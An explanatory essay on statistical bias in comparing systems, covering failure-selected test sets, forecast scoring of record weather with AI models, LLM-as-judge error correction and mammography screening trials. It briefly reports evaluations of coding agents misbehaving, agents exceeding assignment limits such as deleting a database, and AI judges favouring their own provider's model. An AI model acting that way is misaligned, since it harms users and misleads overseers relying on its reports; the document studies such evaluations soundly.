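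Enrichment particularly distorts the share of alarms that are false. Suppose a program detects 90% of tumours and raises a false alarm on 5% of healthy patients. In a test with 1,000 tumour patients and 1,000 healthy ones, it raises 900 correct alarms and 50 false ones, so about 5% of its alarms are false. In a clinic where 1% of patients have a tumour, it would raise 900 correct alarms and 4,950 false ones per 100,000 patients, so about 85% of its alarms would be false, even though it would still miss 10% of tumours.

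### Cases that a system has already failed

Developers naturally keep the cases that went wrong because they want to fix them, but keeping only one system's failures biases the comparison against that system. In the invented example, if the testers keep only the 12 cases that A failed, A fails 100% of them and B fails three, or 25%. If they keep only the four cases that B failed, B fails 100% of them and A fails three, or 75%. A now looks better, although it fails three times as often as B in ordinary use.

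OpenAI's Production Benchmarks is a test set of this kind. The company built it around conversations that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. For sexual content, Sol gave a disallowed reply in 5.2% of these conversations and GPT-5.5 in 5.6%. In the random sample, however, Sol's rate was higher, at 0.07% against 0.05%. That increase was statistically significant only at a lenient 10% threshold, with no correction for the number of categories tested, so it may be noise. Still, someone who saw only the difficult conversations would have had no reason to suspect an increase.

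Part of the problem is chance. Suppose A and B each fail at random on 30% of a class of 1,000 cases, and a tester keeps the 300 that A failed. A's original failure rate on those cases is 100%, while B fails about 30% of them. If the tester runs A again, it will also fail only about 90 of the 300. A looked worse than B only because the tester selected cases that A had happened to fail.

Fresh runs are necessary to remove the luck, but they aren't enough when the cases come from one system's failures, because real systems also have persistent weaknesses. Suppose instead that A always fails on 200 of the 1,000 cases and fails at random on one in eight of the other 800. Its overall failure rate is still 30%. Of the 300 cases it fails the first time, it will fail again on about 212, or 71%. B may have just as many weaknesses, but if they are unrelated to A's, it will fail on only about 30% of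 those 300 cases.

Adding the other system's failures helps. In the invented example, A or B or both failed on 13 cases, which include all ten discordant pairs. A failed on 12 of the 13 and B on four, which gives the correct difference of eight failures. Calculating the failure rates still requires dividing by all 10,000 cases. The comparison works because both systems faced the same cases before anyone selected from them. If A had handled ten times as many cases as B, its failures would dominate the collection even if the two were equally reliable.

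A third system, C, would still have an unfair advantage on those 13 cases, because the set leaves out any case that only C fails. The same bias can affect any comparison between old and new models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a test on conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than its predecessor's, but its replies contained an error only 3% less often because it made more claims. Some of that gain may come from selecting conversations in which earlier models had made mistakes.

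OpenAI also tested coding agents. It took starting points from work by both GPT-5.4 Thinking and an early version of GPT-5.5 and had both models continue from each one, so neither had the advantage of facing only the other's work. The second most severe grade of misbehaviour occurred in 0.01% of each model's continuations, and the most severe never occurred.

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used a procedure called AFLite to remove the examples that a chosen "adversary" model found easy from language tests, and repeated this with 18 adversaries. Stronger adversaries produced harder tests, but the ranking of the other models could change with the choice of adversary. In smaller experiments on two datasets that people had written to fool a particular model, that model performed disproportionately badly.

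Phang and colleagues also found that AFLite selected too many examples on which the human labellers disagreed. This could happen because selecting failures also selects mistakes in the answer key. Suppose the key is wrong on 100 of 10,000 questions, and a system is truly wrong on 50 of the others. If the system answers the 100 correctly, those answers will count as failures. A tester who keeps only the 150 apparent failures raises the share of questions with a wrong key from 1% to two thirds. OpenAI found a similar problem when GPT-5.5 scored badly on hate speech in the difficult conversations. The model had translated hateful text at users' request, which the company's policy allows.

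Alternatively, someone who has seen no outputs can choose the cases. A hospital could ask a nurse to pick 200 difficult patients based on their admission notes, before either program has read the notes. This method can waste effort because the nurse may pick patients who are difficult for people but easy for the programs. Whoever picks them, hard cases such as the 32 in *ClinEdge* can't provide failure rates for ordinary use unless the testers know how often such cases arise.

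### The forecaster's dilemma

Testers who choose cases by their outcomes can favour one system even if they ignore every system's output. A bank that tests fraud detectors only on fraudulent payments will give a perfect score to a detector that blocks every payment.

If people judge forecasters only after disasters, forecasters must choose between giving their honest opinion and exaggerating the danger, a problem Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) named in *Forecaster's Dilemma*. The consequences for forecasters can be severe. In 2012 an Italian court sentenced six scientists to six years in prison for manslaughter because they had failed to warn the public before an earthquake in L'Aquila that killed 309 people. They were acquitted three years later.

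Lerch and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a simulation. Each outcome was the sum of a predictable part and an unpredictable part, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. The "perfect" forecaster knew the predictable part and forecast exactly that. The "extremist" knew it too, but always added 2.5. These were their mean squared errors, where lower is better:

| | All outcomes | Largest 5% of outcomes |
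|---|---:|---:|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

Over all outcomes, the extremist's error is ten times as large. On the largest 5%, the extremist wins.

The largest outcomes are mostly those where the unpredictable part happened to be large, so even a perfect forecast is too low for them on average, and the shortfall grows with the outcome. In this simulation, the perfect forecast averages 0.67 when the outcome is 2, which is 1.33 too low, and 1 when the outcome is 3, which is 2 too low.

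*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the everyday example of a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday. If the manager checks the demand forecasts only for days when this happens, the forecasts will look too low even if they are *calibrated*, meaning that events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time.

Even when systems give probabilities, scoring only the disasters favours those that exaggerate the risk. Suppose the chance of a flood is 10% on each of 100 days, and floods occur on ten of them. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened (1 for a flood, 0 for none), so lower is better. On the ten flood days, an honest forecaster who always says 10% scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81, and an alarmist who always says 100% scores zero. Over all 100 days, the honest forecaster scores 0.09 and the alarmist 0.9.

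The Brier score is *proper*, meaning that, over all cases, forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. This is no longer guaranteed if testers keep only the cases where the event occurred. Testers can sample those cases more heavily, provided they also include some cases where the event did not occur and weight the sample correctly.

### Two ways to score extreme events

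Many weather models give a single number, such as tomorrow's temperature, rather than a probability. Researchers have used two versions of squared error to judge how well these models forecast extremes.

The *outcome-weighted mean squared error* is the average of (x − y)² over only the cases where the outcome was extreme, where x is the forecast and y the outcome. False alarms don't raise this error because the average excludes cases without an extreme outcome. For temperature records, the best strategy for minimising the error is to forecast, every day, the average temperature expected if a record were broken that day.

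The *threshold-weighted mean squared error* averages over all cases. For a heat record with threshold t, each case contributes the following:

| Case | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Hit (forecast and outcome both above t) | (x − y)² |
| Miss (only the outcome above t) | (y − t)² |
| False alarm (only the forecast above t) | (x − t)² + 2(x − t)(t − y) |
| Neither above t | 0 |

Suppose a town's record high is 40 °C. On Monday the temperature reaches 42 °C, and on Tuesday it reaches 38 °C. A cautious model forecasts 39 °C for Monday and 37 °C for Tuesday, and a bold model forecasts 41 °C for both days.

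The outcome-weighted error counts only Monday. The cautious model's error is (39 − 42)² = 9 and the bold model's is (41 − 42)² = 1, so the bold model does much better.

The threshold-weighted error counts both days. The cautious model's miss on Monday contributes (42 − 40)² = 4 and its Tuesday forecast contributes nothing, for an average of 2. The bold model's hit on Monday contributes 1 and its false alarm on Tuesday contributes (41 − 40)² + 2 × (41 − 40) × (40 − 38) = 5, for an average of 3, so the cautious model now has the lower error. Both models have an ordinary mean squared error of 5.

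The threshold-weighted error has its own bias, because it can penalise a false alarm more than a miss of the same size. Suppose one model forecasts 39 °C and the temperature reaches 41 °C, while another forecasts 41 °C and it reaches 39 °C. Both are wrong by two degrees, but the miss adds 1 to the total error and the false alarm adds 3. This 3:1 ratio comes from the mathematics of rewarding forecasts of the average outcome, not from the harm that a missed heatwave or an unnecessary warning would cause.

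### Record heat, cold and wind in 2022

*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied both scores to the same forecasts. It compared HRES, the European Centre's physics-based model, with three AI models: Pangu-Weather from Huawei, GraphCast from Google DeepMind and Aurora from Microsoft. All four made forecasts from 708 start times in 2022, for one, three, five, seven and ten days ahead. None of the AI models had trained on data from that year.

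The cases were all land locations outside Antarctica on a grid of 0.25 degrees, about 28 km at the equator. An outcome was a record if it was hotter, colder or windier than anything at that location in the same calendar month from 1979 to 2017. This gave every model the same cases, thresholds and reference data.

The table gives each model's miss rate, the share of actual records that it did not predict, followed by its false-alarm ratio, the share of its predicted records that did not occur:

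| | Heat | Cold | Wind |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| HRES | 47% / 65% | 49% / 46% | 62% / 62% |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% / 50% | 94% / 43% | 96% / 76% |
| GraphCast | 70% / 50% | 70% / 37% | 91% / 68% |
| Aurora | 73% / 29% | 65% / 22% | 90% / 36% |

HRES missed the fewest records of every kind. Aurora had the lowest false-alarm ratios, but it rarely predicted a record. For every 100 heat records that occurred, HRES predicted 152 and Aurora 38. For every 100 wind records, HRES predicted 99 and Aurora 15.

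These differences explain much of the change in the rankings. HRES generally had the lowest outcome-weighted error for heat, cold and wind at every range, and Pangu-Weather generally had the highest. Aurora generally had the lowest threshold-weighted error, and at longer ranges HRES did considerably worse on this measure than all three AI models. Even Pangu-Weather often did better than HRES, despite missing 94% of cold records and 96% of wind records. False alarms made up 65% to 86% of HRES's threshold-weighted error, and the outcome-weighted error excludes them.

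Biegert and colleagues also tried to measure how much useful information each forecast contained. A model that is always three degrees too low still provides information, because anyone who knows about the error can add three degrees. They used the 2022 results to convert each model's forecasts into the probabilities that best fitted what happened, then scored those probabilities on records. HRES no longer had a consistent lead. Aurora was best for heat at ten days, Aurora and GraphCast beat HRES for cold at medium and long ranges, and the differences for wind shrank at longer ranges.

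A separate breakdown of the threshold-weighted error gave a similar result. The models differed little in how well they distinguished likely records from unlikely ones, although Pangu-Weather was consistently the weakest. Most of the gap came from miscalibration, as HRES predicted records too readily by this score's standard.

The choice of region also affected the results. When Biegert and colleagues added the oceans and Antarctica, HRES's miss rate for heat records rose from 47% to 84%, and Aurora beat it on heat even by the outcome-weighted error. HRES still led on cold and wind by that score. The confidence intervals treat scores at different places and times as independent, but a single heatwave can break records at hundreds of neighbouring locations, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

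### Why the earlier ranking favoured HRES

Zhang and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion about AI models six months earlier, using 2020 and 2018 data. For 2020, they measured each model's error only on the 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. This measure is the outcome-weighted error, apart from a square root that doesn't affect the ranking. In a press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026), co-author Sebastian Engelke said that "for the most extreme and potentially high-impact events, physics-based models remain indispensable".

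The later study finds the same ranking with the same kind of score, but not with other kinds, which suggests that the quoted claim was too strong. Zhang co-wrote both papers, so the challenge to the original result comes partly from one of its own authors.

But Zhang and colleagues knew about the forecaster's dilemma and ran several checks. They warned against using the error on observed records as the only criterion. They also raised and lowered each model's forecasts by varying amounts to see how many records it would catch at different levels of false alarms. HRES did better than GraphCast for heat, cold and wind at every range, and better than the other two AI models they tested. This is the most persuasive evidence that HRES had a real advantage in 2020, because a model can't do better on this test just by predicting more records. The result is hard to reconcile with the finding that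 the models in 2022 contained similar information, though the two studies used different years, partly different models and different reference data.

In another check, Zhang and colleagues selected cases by forecast rather than outcome, keeping only those where both HRES and GraphCast predicted a record. HRES again did better. However, this selection leaves out every case where only HRES predicted a record, including both false alarms and correct forecasts, so the check doesn't show which model's forecasts were more useful.

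Zhang and colleagues also found that the AI models' forecasts fell further short the more an event exceeded the old record. They took this as a sign that the models can't extrapolate beyond their training data. But the perfect forecaster in Lerch and colleagues' simulation shows the same pattern, so the growing shortfall is weak evidence by itself. HRES's shortfall grew much less, and that difference is more informative.

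A common explanation for the difference is that the AI models in these studies learned to forecast the average of the possible outcomes, which smooths out extremes, while HRES simulates one possible course of the weather. This explains why the AI models predict so few records, but it doesn't fully explain why HRES has smaller errors when records occur. If the perfect forecaster in the simulation added random noise as large as the unpredictable part of the outcome, its forecasts would be as variable as the outcomes, but its squared error on the largest 5% would rise from 2.12 to about 2.79. More extreme forecasts only benefit from this scoring if they come at the right times. HRES predicted too many heat records over land but about the right number for cold and wind, so its lead on cold and wind may partly reflect real skill. That lead may also come partly from the reference data, which the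 European Centre's own system produced.

### Comparing probabilities, and choosing the cost of a miss

One way to avoid comparing an average with a single simulation is to compare systems that produce many possible forecasts. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) does this for heat over land in 2022, comparing two AI systems, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, with the European Centre's physics-based *ensemble*, a set of 50 simulations with slightly different starting conditions. The forecast probability of breaking a record is the share of simulations that exceed it.

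Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for record heat was 24% better than the physics-based ensemble's, and WeatherGen's was 21% better. These scores cover all cases, so a system can't improve them by predicting records indiscriminately. The physics-based ensemble also missed more records. Depending on the forecast range, 39% to 45% of actual records were hotter than every one of its simulations, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2. The AI systems' lead was less consistent when Wessel and colleagues changed the reference data.

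They also applied a standard statistical correction to the physics-based ensemble. This reduced its misses, meaning records above every simulation, to between 9% and 16% of records, about the same as for the AI systems. But the corrected ensemble predicted records about 40% more often than they occurred, and its Brier score was still worse than the AI systems', so counting only misses would have made the systems look equal.

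Even a score that covers all cases may favour one kind of model over another. *Evaluating extreme precipitation forecasts* (Loveday and Hertneky, 2025) describes a "double penalty" for detailed forecasts. A model that predicts a violent storm 10 km from where it strikes gets a false alarm at one place and a miss at the other. A coarser model that predicts no storm gets only the miss, although a meteorologist would probably find the first forecast more useful.

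To reduce this effect, Loveday and Hertneky treated all the forecasts in the area around a rain gauge as a set of possible outcomes. They compared a version of GraphCast with HRRR, a US physics-based model with a 3 km grid, over 32 months using the same gauges and times. Widening the area changed HRRR's scores for extreme rain more than GraphCast's. When the two models' areas were about the same size, HRRR was better only at short lead times. A test plan should therefore specify the size of the area.

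Testers also have to decide how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one miss, because the answer can change which system they should prefer. In Biegert and colleagues' figures, for every 1,000 heat records over land, HRES caught about 263 more than Aurora and raised about 878 more false alarms, or 3.3 for each additional record caught. For cold and wind, it raised about two more false alarms per additional record. On the heat figures, a city that can open cooling centres cheaply might accept ten false alarms to catch one more record, so it should prefer HRES. A factory that loses a day's production whenever it shuts down might accept only one, so it should prefer Aurora.

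## Establishing which cases were failures

In the invented example, A fails on 12 of 10,000 cases and B fails on four, but a checker who misjudges 1% of the answers will make about 100 mistakes per system.

### How to check an answer

The check needs a reference standard that doesn't depend on any of the systems. If an agent reports that it has cancelled an order, the testers should look in the shop's database. Records can also depend on a system indirectly. Suppose a hospital takes the true diagnoses from notes that doctors wrote with A's suggestions on the screen. If A's suggestion led a doctor to a wrong diagnosis, the notes will contain that diagnosis, and B's correct answer will count as a failure.

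Anyone who has to judge an answer shouldn't know which system gave it. Testers can remove names and shuffle the answers, though a system's style may still give it away. Assessors shouldn't see anyone else's verdict either. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of language models that recommend titles missing from a catalogue, used a labelling form that showed people an AI judge's verdict. The paper acknowledges that this pulls the labels towards the judge, which makes the judge look more accurate than it is.

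Two people should assess each answer separately, and the plan should specify how to resolve disagreements, usually by having a third person decide. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) compared three AI judges of agents' behaviour with a human annotator. One judge disagreed with the annotator on three of ten runs, and the authors concluded that the annotator had misread the rubric. That may well be right, but it would be more convincing if a second person had reached the same conclusion without knowing which verdict was the judge's.

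Some failures also take time to appear. An agent that enters the wrong bank details for an employee may cause no visible harm until payday, and a tumour that a radiologist misses may not cause symptoms for a year or more. The testers need to wait long enough to catch such failures, and the same length of time for every system. But if they wait too long, they'll also count as misses tumours that began after the scan.

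### Small judging errors and rare failures

It is expensive to have two people read 20,000 answers, so testers often use a language model as the judge. Suppose the judge catches 90% of real failures and wrongly flags 1% of sound answers. It will flag this many answers from each system:

A: 0.9 × 12 + 0.01 × 9,988 ≈ 111

B: 0.9 × 4 + 0.01 × 9,996 ≈ 104

A fails three times as often as B, but the judge flags it only 7% more often.

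In general, if θ is the true failure rate, r the share of failures that the judge catches and f the share of sound answers that it wrongly flags, then the share of answers flagged is

p = rθ + f(1 − θ)

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula at Pinterest, where a language model labels samples of posts to estimate how often users see content that breaks the rules. When violations are rare, f matters much more than r. If 0.1% of views are violations and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, about half of its flags are false. B's failure rate is only 0.04%, so to keep false flags to a tenth of B's total, the judge could wrongly flag only about one in 25,000 sound answers.

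The expected gap between the systems actually survives quite well. Subtracting one system's formula from the other's gives (r − f)(θ_A − θ_B), so a gap of eight failures becomes a gap of about seven flags. But those seven are now mixed with about 200 false flags. If the false flags fall independently on the two systems, B will end up with more flags than A about 30% of the time. (The judge may instead make the same mistake on both systems' answers to a case, perhaps because the rubric is ambiguous. Those false flags cancel in a paired comparison.)

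The problem is worse if the judge wrongly flags one system's sound answers more often than the other's. If it wrongly flags 1% of A's sound answers but 1.1% of B's, perhaps because B writes longer answers, it will flag B about 114 times, and B will look slightly worse than A.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

Rearranging the formula gives an estimate of the true failure rate:

θ = (p − f)/(r − f)

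Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language-model judges. It is exact if the testers know r and f, but they have to estimate both from human-checked answers, and when failures are rare, a tiny error in f ruins the result. If the testers estimate f as 1.05% instead of the true 1%, they will conclude that A failed about six times and B a negative number of times. Even with 2,000 checked sound answers, the standard error of f would be about 0.22 percentage points, over four times the 0.05-point error in this example.

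The correction can produce negative rates. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, it gave plausible results for Amazon's catalogue, but three of the four corrected rates were below zero for the film catalogue MovieLens, where people had labelled only three titles as missing.

The correction does not help when a judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge that evaluates agents handling customers' transactions and found that it caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect. In one part of the study the judge flagged nothing, but that did not show the agents were free of defects.

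Comparing two systems is harder still because a judge may grade one more accurately than the other. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measures a judge's quality by J = r − f, the score Peirce proposed for Finley's tornado forecasts. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags at random. The correction divides by J, so a weak judge magnifies every other error. On biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. When Fiedler used the same correction for both models in biology, a comparison favoured the less accurate model with high confidence.

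Fiedler advises measuring J separately for each model before relying on a shared correction. That is sensible when errors are common, but B has only four failures. If the judge catches three of them, the 95% confidence interval for r runs from 19% to 99%.

*ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within the limits of an assignment, treats the corrected rate as a secondary result. It first reports the violations that a program can verify, then adds an AI judge's flags on other runs. It uses the correction only to see how much the judge's errors might matter. This order also suits rare failures, since few people will dispute a log that shows a deleted database.

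### Having people check the flagged answers

A more reliable remedy is for people to check every answer that the judge flags. In the invented example, they would read about 214 answers instead of 20,000. If they make no mistakes, they will confirm about 11 failures for A and four for B, close to the true counts. This table compares that approach with some others:

| | A | B |
|---|---:|---:|
| True failures | 12 | 4 |
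| Flagged by one judge | 111 | 104 |
| Flagged by either of two judges | 211 | 203 |
| Flagged by both of two judges | 11 | 4 |
| Flagged by one judge and confirmed by people | 11 | 4 |

The rows with two judges assume that both have the same error rates and that their mistakes are independent. Assuming independence is optimistic because an ambiguous rubric can mislead both judges. Requiring both to flag a case also misses 19% of real failures, compared with 10% for a single judge.

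When the judge flags one system's answer, human assessors should also check the other system's answer to the same case. Otherwise, if both systems fail and the judge catches only one failure, the testers will wrongly record the pair as discordant. If the judge catches 90% of failures, this happens on 18% of shared failures. The assessors should also receive some unflagged answers, so that they can't assume everything they read is suspect.

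A human check can also show that the answer key was too narrow. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) tested AI judges on answers that repeated or avoided a planted false claim. Reviewers looked at 25 answers that were labeled as avoiding the claim but that a judge had flagged. In 22 of them the judge had found another real error, in two the label was wrong, and one was unclear. The authors chose these cases to learn why judges and labels disagreed, so the results don't give a rate of false alarms.

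The check cannot find failures that the judge didn't flag. This does little harm if the judge misses the same share of each system's failures. But if it catches only 30% of A's failures and 90% of B's, people would confirm an average of 3.6 failures for each system, and A would look as safe as B. Nearly nine failures would remain among about 19,800 unflagged answers, and a random sample of 1,000 of those answers would contain none of them about 64% of the time.

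Testers can improve their chances of finding missed failures by checking more of the unflagged answers that look doubtful, as long as they record the sampling rates. For each of its three judges, *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* sampled four flagged runs, three unflagged runs and three borderline runs, then weighted the results to represent the full set. According to the paper, ten runs can expose a badly wrong judge but can't put a tight limit on its error rate.

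### AI judges of medical answers

A judge might be easier on one system because the same company made both the judge and the system. Afrasyab (July 2026) tested this in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, using 50 conversations from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health conversations for testing chatbots. Afrasyab deleted the second half of the user's last message in each conversation. A good answer would acknowledge the missing information, express uncertainty or ask a question. A confident answer that ignored the gap counted as a failure.

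Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each answered all 50 conversations. The same four models then judged all 200 answers. Two independent clinicians and Afrasyab, who is a physician, labelled 50 of the answers without knowing which model had written them or what the AI judges had decided. By majority vote, they found 23 failures and 27 sound answers. The AI judges made these errors against that standard:

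| Judge | Failures missed (of 23) | Sound answers flagged (of 27) |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | 16 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 12 | 3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 10 | 4 |

Even the strictest judge, Grok, missed 43% of the failures. Combining the judges helped only partly, because they shared many mistakes. All four judges approved 31 answers, but the stricter of the two independent clinicians rejected eight of those.

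These numbers are weak evidence of how the judges would do when failures are rare. GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged one of 27 sound answers, which is compatible with a false-flag rate from 0.1% to 19%. Checking its flags would be easy at the low end of that range, but at the high end it would flag about 1,900 of every 10,000 sound answers.

GPT-5.5 found failures in 14% of its own answers, while the other three judges found failures in 30% of them on average. GPT-5.5 had the second-lowest failure rate of the four models under its own judging, but the third-lowest when Afrasyab excluded each model's judgments of its own answers.

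Part of this gap arose because GPT-5.5 was the most lenient judge overall. Adjusting for that leniency reduced the advantage it gave itself from 16 percentage points to about 10, and the 95% interval for the adjusted effect included zero. Across all four models, judges tended to favour the model from their own provider (p = 0.04). Afrasyab calculated this p-value by comparing the real matching of judges to models with all 24 possible matchings. The real matching produced the largest effect, so the p-value was 1/24, the smallest the test could give. With only one model per provider, the study also can't separate favouritism towards a company's own model from a preference for a familiar style of writing.

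The bias may depend on how much room the judge has for interpretation. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the judge came from the same company as one of the four models tested. It underestimated that model's error rate by 4.1 percentage points and the others' by 3.9, a negligible difference. But it only had to match titles to catalogue entries, and it was not shown which model had suggested them. For grading free text, it is safer to choose a judge from a company with no system in the comparison.

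Afrasyab acknowledges several weaknesses in the study. The two independent clinicians agreed on only 37 of the 50 answers, with the stricter one approving 52% and the other 70%. Afrasyab's own labels matched the stricter clinician's on 47 answers, so those two largely determined the majority vote. Measured against the more lenient clinician, only GPT-5.5 was clearly too lenient as a judge. The clinicians may have had different standards, since some doctors would always ask for the missing details before giving advice and others would give conditional advice straight away.

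Afrasyab also founded the company that paid for the study, and personally audited the shortened messages. Of the 33 distinct messages behind the labelled answers, 24 broke off mid-word and 14 could still be answered. The conversations were the first 50 in the data set, not a random sample, and Afrasyab added the panel of four judges only after reviewers commented. The findings are a good reason to distrust a judge from a competitor's provider, but weak evidence about which of the four models is safest.

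### Checking only the flagged cases

In medicine, *partial verification* is often unavoidable. Doctors biopsy women whose mammograms look suspicious, but they can't justify a biopsy for every woman whose mammogram looks normal, so nobody knows how many cancers there were in total.

It is still possible to compare two screening programs. Suppose that D women have cancer, that program A flags *a* of them and program B flags *b*, and that doctors investigate every woman whom either program flags. The programs' detection rates are *a*/D and *b*/D. Neither can be calculated, because D includes the women whose cancers both programs missed. But the ratio of the two rates is

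(*a*/D) ÷ (*b*/D) = *a*/*b*

The unknown total cancels. For the same reason, the ratio of the programs' false-alarm rates equals the ratio of their false alarms.

This doesn't work for missed cancers, the failures that matter most here. The programs miss D − *a* and D − *b* cancers, and the ratio of those numbers depends on D, although their difference, *b* − *a*, does not. Testers can therefore learn how many more cancers A missed than B, but not whether A missed twice as many or only 5% more.

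The derivation also requires doctors to investigate both programs' flags equally well. If a flag from B leads to a biopsy but a flag from A leads only to a second look at the image, some cancers that A caught will go unconfirmed, and *a* will be too low.

### ScreenTrustCAD

*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports on ScreenTrustCAD, a trial that used this design. Between April 2021 and June 2022, two radiologists and an AI program from Lunit independently read the mammograms of 55,581 women at a Stockholm hospital. The researchers had fixed the program's threshold for an abnormal reading before the first woman took part.

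If any of the three flagged a mammogram, two radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman for further examination. The three readers flagged 6,002 women. The radiologists recalled 1,716 of them, 414 had a biopsy, and 269 had cancer. Because every woman had all three readings, the researchers could work out what each combination of readers would have found:

| Readers | Women flagged | Women recalled | Cancers found | Cancers relative to two radiologists (95% interval) |
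|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 | 1.00 |
| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 | 1.04 (1.00–1.09) |
| AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 | 0.98 (0.93–1.04) |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 | 1.08 (1.04–1.11) |

The counts are consistent with one another and with the ratios. (One sentence in the paper's discussion puts the gain from replacing a radiologist with AI at 6%, but 261/250 is a gain of 4%.)

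AI alone found 246 cancers, and the two radiologists found 250. The AI flagged 19 that both radiologists had missed, and missed 23 that at least one of them had flagged.

Any comparison of misses depends heavily on the unknown total number of cancers. If the 269 cancers were the only ones, two radiologists missed 19 and one radiologist with AI missed eight, so the two radiologists missed more than twice as many. If another 100 women had cancers that no reader flagged, the misses rise to 119 and 108, and the two radiologists missed only 10% more. In both cases, one radiologist with AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists.

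The trial did not treat all flags quite equally. In the discussion, the radiologists could see the AI's scores, and they knew when two colleagues had found nothing suspicious. By subtraction, the AI alone flagged 1,898 women, and the radiologists recalled 87 of them, or 5%, compared with 40% of the women whom at least one radiologist had flagged. Dembrower and colleagues suspect that the radiologists were too ready to dismiss the AI's flags, which would make the AI look worse than it was.

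Although the AI's flags may also have been less reliable, 22% of the recalled women flagged only by the AI had cancer, compared with 15% of the other recalled women. This suggests that the radiologists required stronger evidence to recall a woman whom only the AI had flagged, so some of the cancers it detected may have gone unconfirmed.

Dembrower and colleagues planned a 23-month follow-up to find cancers that appeared later, so that they could calculate approximate detection rates. The follow-up can't show how many later cancers each combination of readers would have prevented, because every woman had the benefit of all three readings.

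### Later screening studies

*Interval cancers* are cancers found between a normal screening result and the next screening round. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* could count them because it used 115,973 old mammograms from British screening services, with 39 months of follow-up. Google's program flagged 54.1% of the cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. The program also flagged 25% of the interval cancers. It raised false alarms on 5.7% of healthy cases, compared with 4.8% for the reader.

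By comparison, two radiologists would appear to catch 93% of cancers if we took ScreenTrustCAD's 269 cancers as the full total. The two studies differ in other ways, including the number of readers, but much of the gap probably comes from cancers that appeared later. Some of the cancers in the British study may have been invisible or absent at the time of the scan. Counting them lowers the detection rates of both the program and the reader, but it doesn't change how many more cancers the program found.

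Another British study, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, examined what happens when people review an AI's flags. It used the records of 50,000 women and had 22 readers settle 8,732 disputed or otherwise referred cases. The readers rejected many of the AI's false alarms, but they also overruled the AI on some women whose cancers were found before or at the next screening round. People who check flagged cases can therefore discard real failures, as Dembrower and colleagues suspected.

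The definition of a negative case can hide this kind of mistake. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, a prospective study with a design similar to ScreenTrustCAD's, a case counted as negative if the radiologists recommended no further examination. Under that rule, if the AI flags a cancer that the radiologists wrongly dismiss, the study records a false alarm by the AI.

A randomised trial avoids some of these problems by giving each woman only one kind of screening. It loses the advantages of pairing, but it can link later cancers to the screening method each woman had, which a paired trial can't do. The Swedish MASAI trial used this design with over 100,000 women. The ecancer article *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports that women who had AI-supported screening received 12% fewer breast cancer diagnoses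 in the years that followed.

### Weather models and their reference data

Weather researchers can check every forecast, but their record of the weather is imperfect too. For places without a thermometer, they rely on data sets that combine observations with a physics-based model. Wessel and colleagues used two such data sets from the European Centre in their October 2026 comparison of forecasts of record heat. ERA5 is a reconstruction of past weather on a grid of about 31 km. HRES-fc0 is the estimate of current conditions from which the HRES forecasts start, on a grid of about 9 km.

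The two data sets differ on which records occurred. Even with the same thresholds, HRES-fc0 contains 795,818 cases of record heat over land in 2022, and ERA5 contains 622,799. Only 317,268 cases appear in both, though many of the others fell on similar days in neighbouring places.

The ranking depended on the data set used for scoring. WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen clearly led the physics-based ensemble when scored against HRES-fc0. Against ERA5, the ensemble had the better Brier score for record heat at 72 hours, when it was night over most of the land, but the AI systems were ahead at 84 hours, when it was mostly day.

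Both AI systems had trained on HRES-fc0, which probably explains much of this. They gave higher probabilities than the ensemble to records that appear only in HRES-fc0, and those forecasts count as hits against HRES-fc0 but as false alarms against ERA5. GenCast, an earlier AI model trained only on ERA5, showed the opposite pattern for 2020. It clearly beat the physics-based ensemble when Wessel and colleagues used ERA5 as the reference, and did worst of all the models when they used HRES-fc0. A system trained on data from the same source as the reference data has an advantage, much like a chatbot graded by its own provider's judge model.

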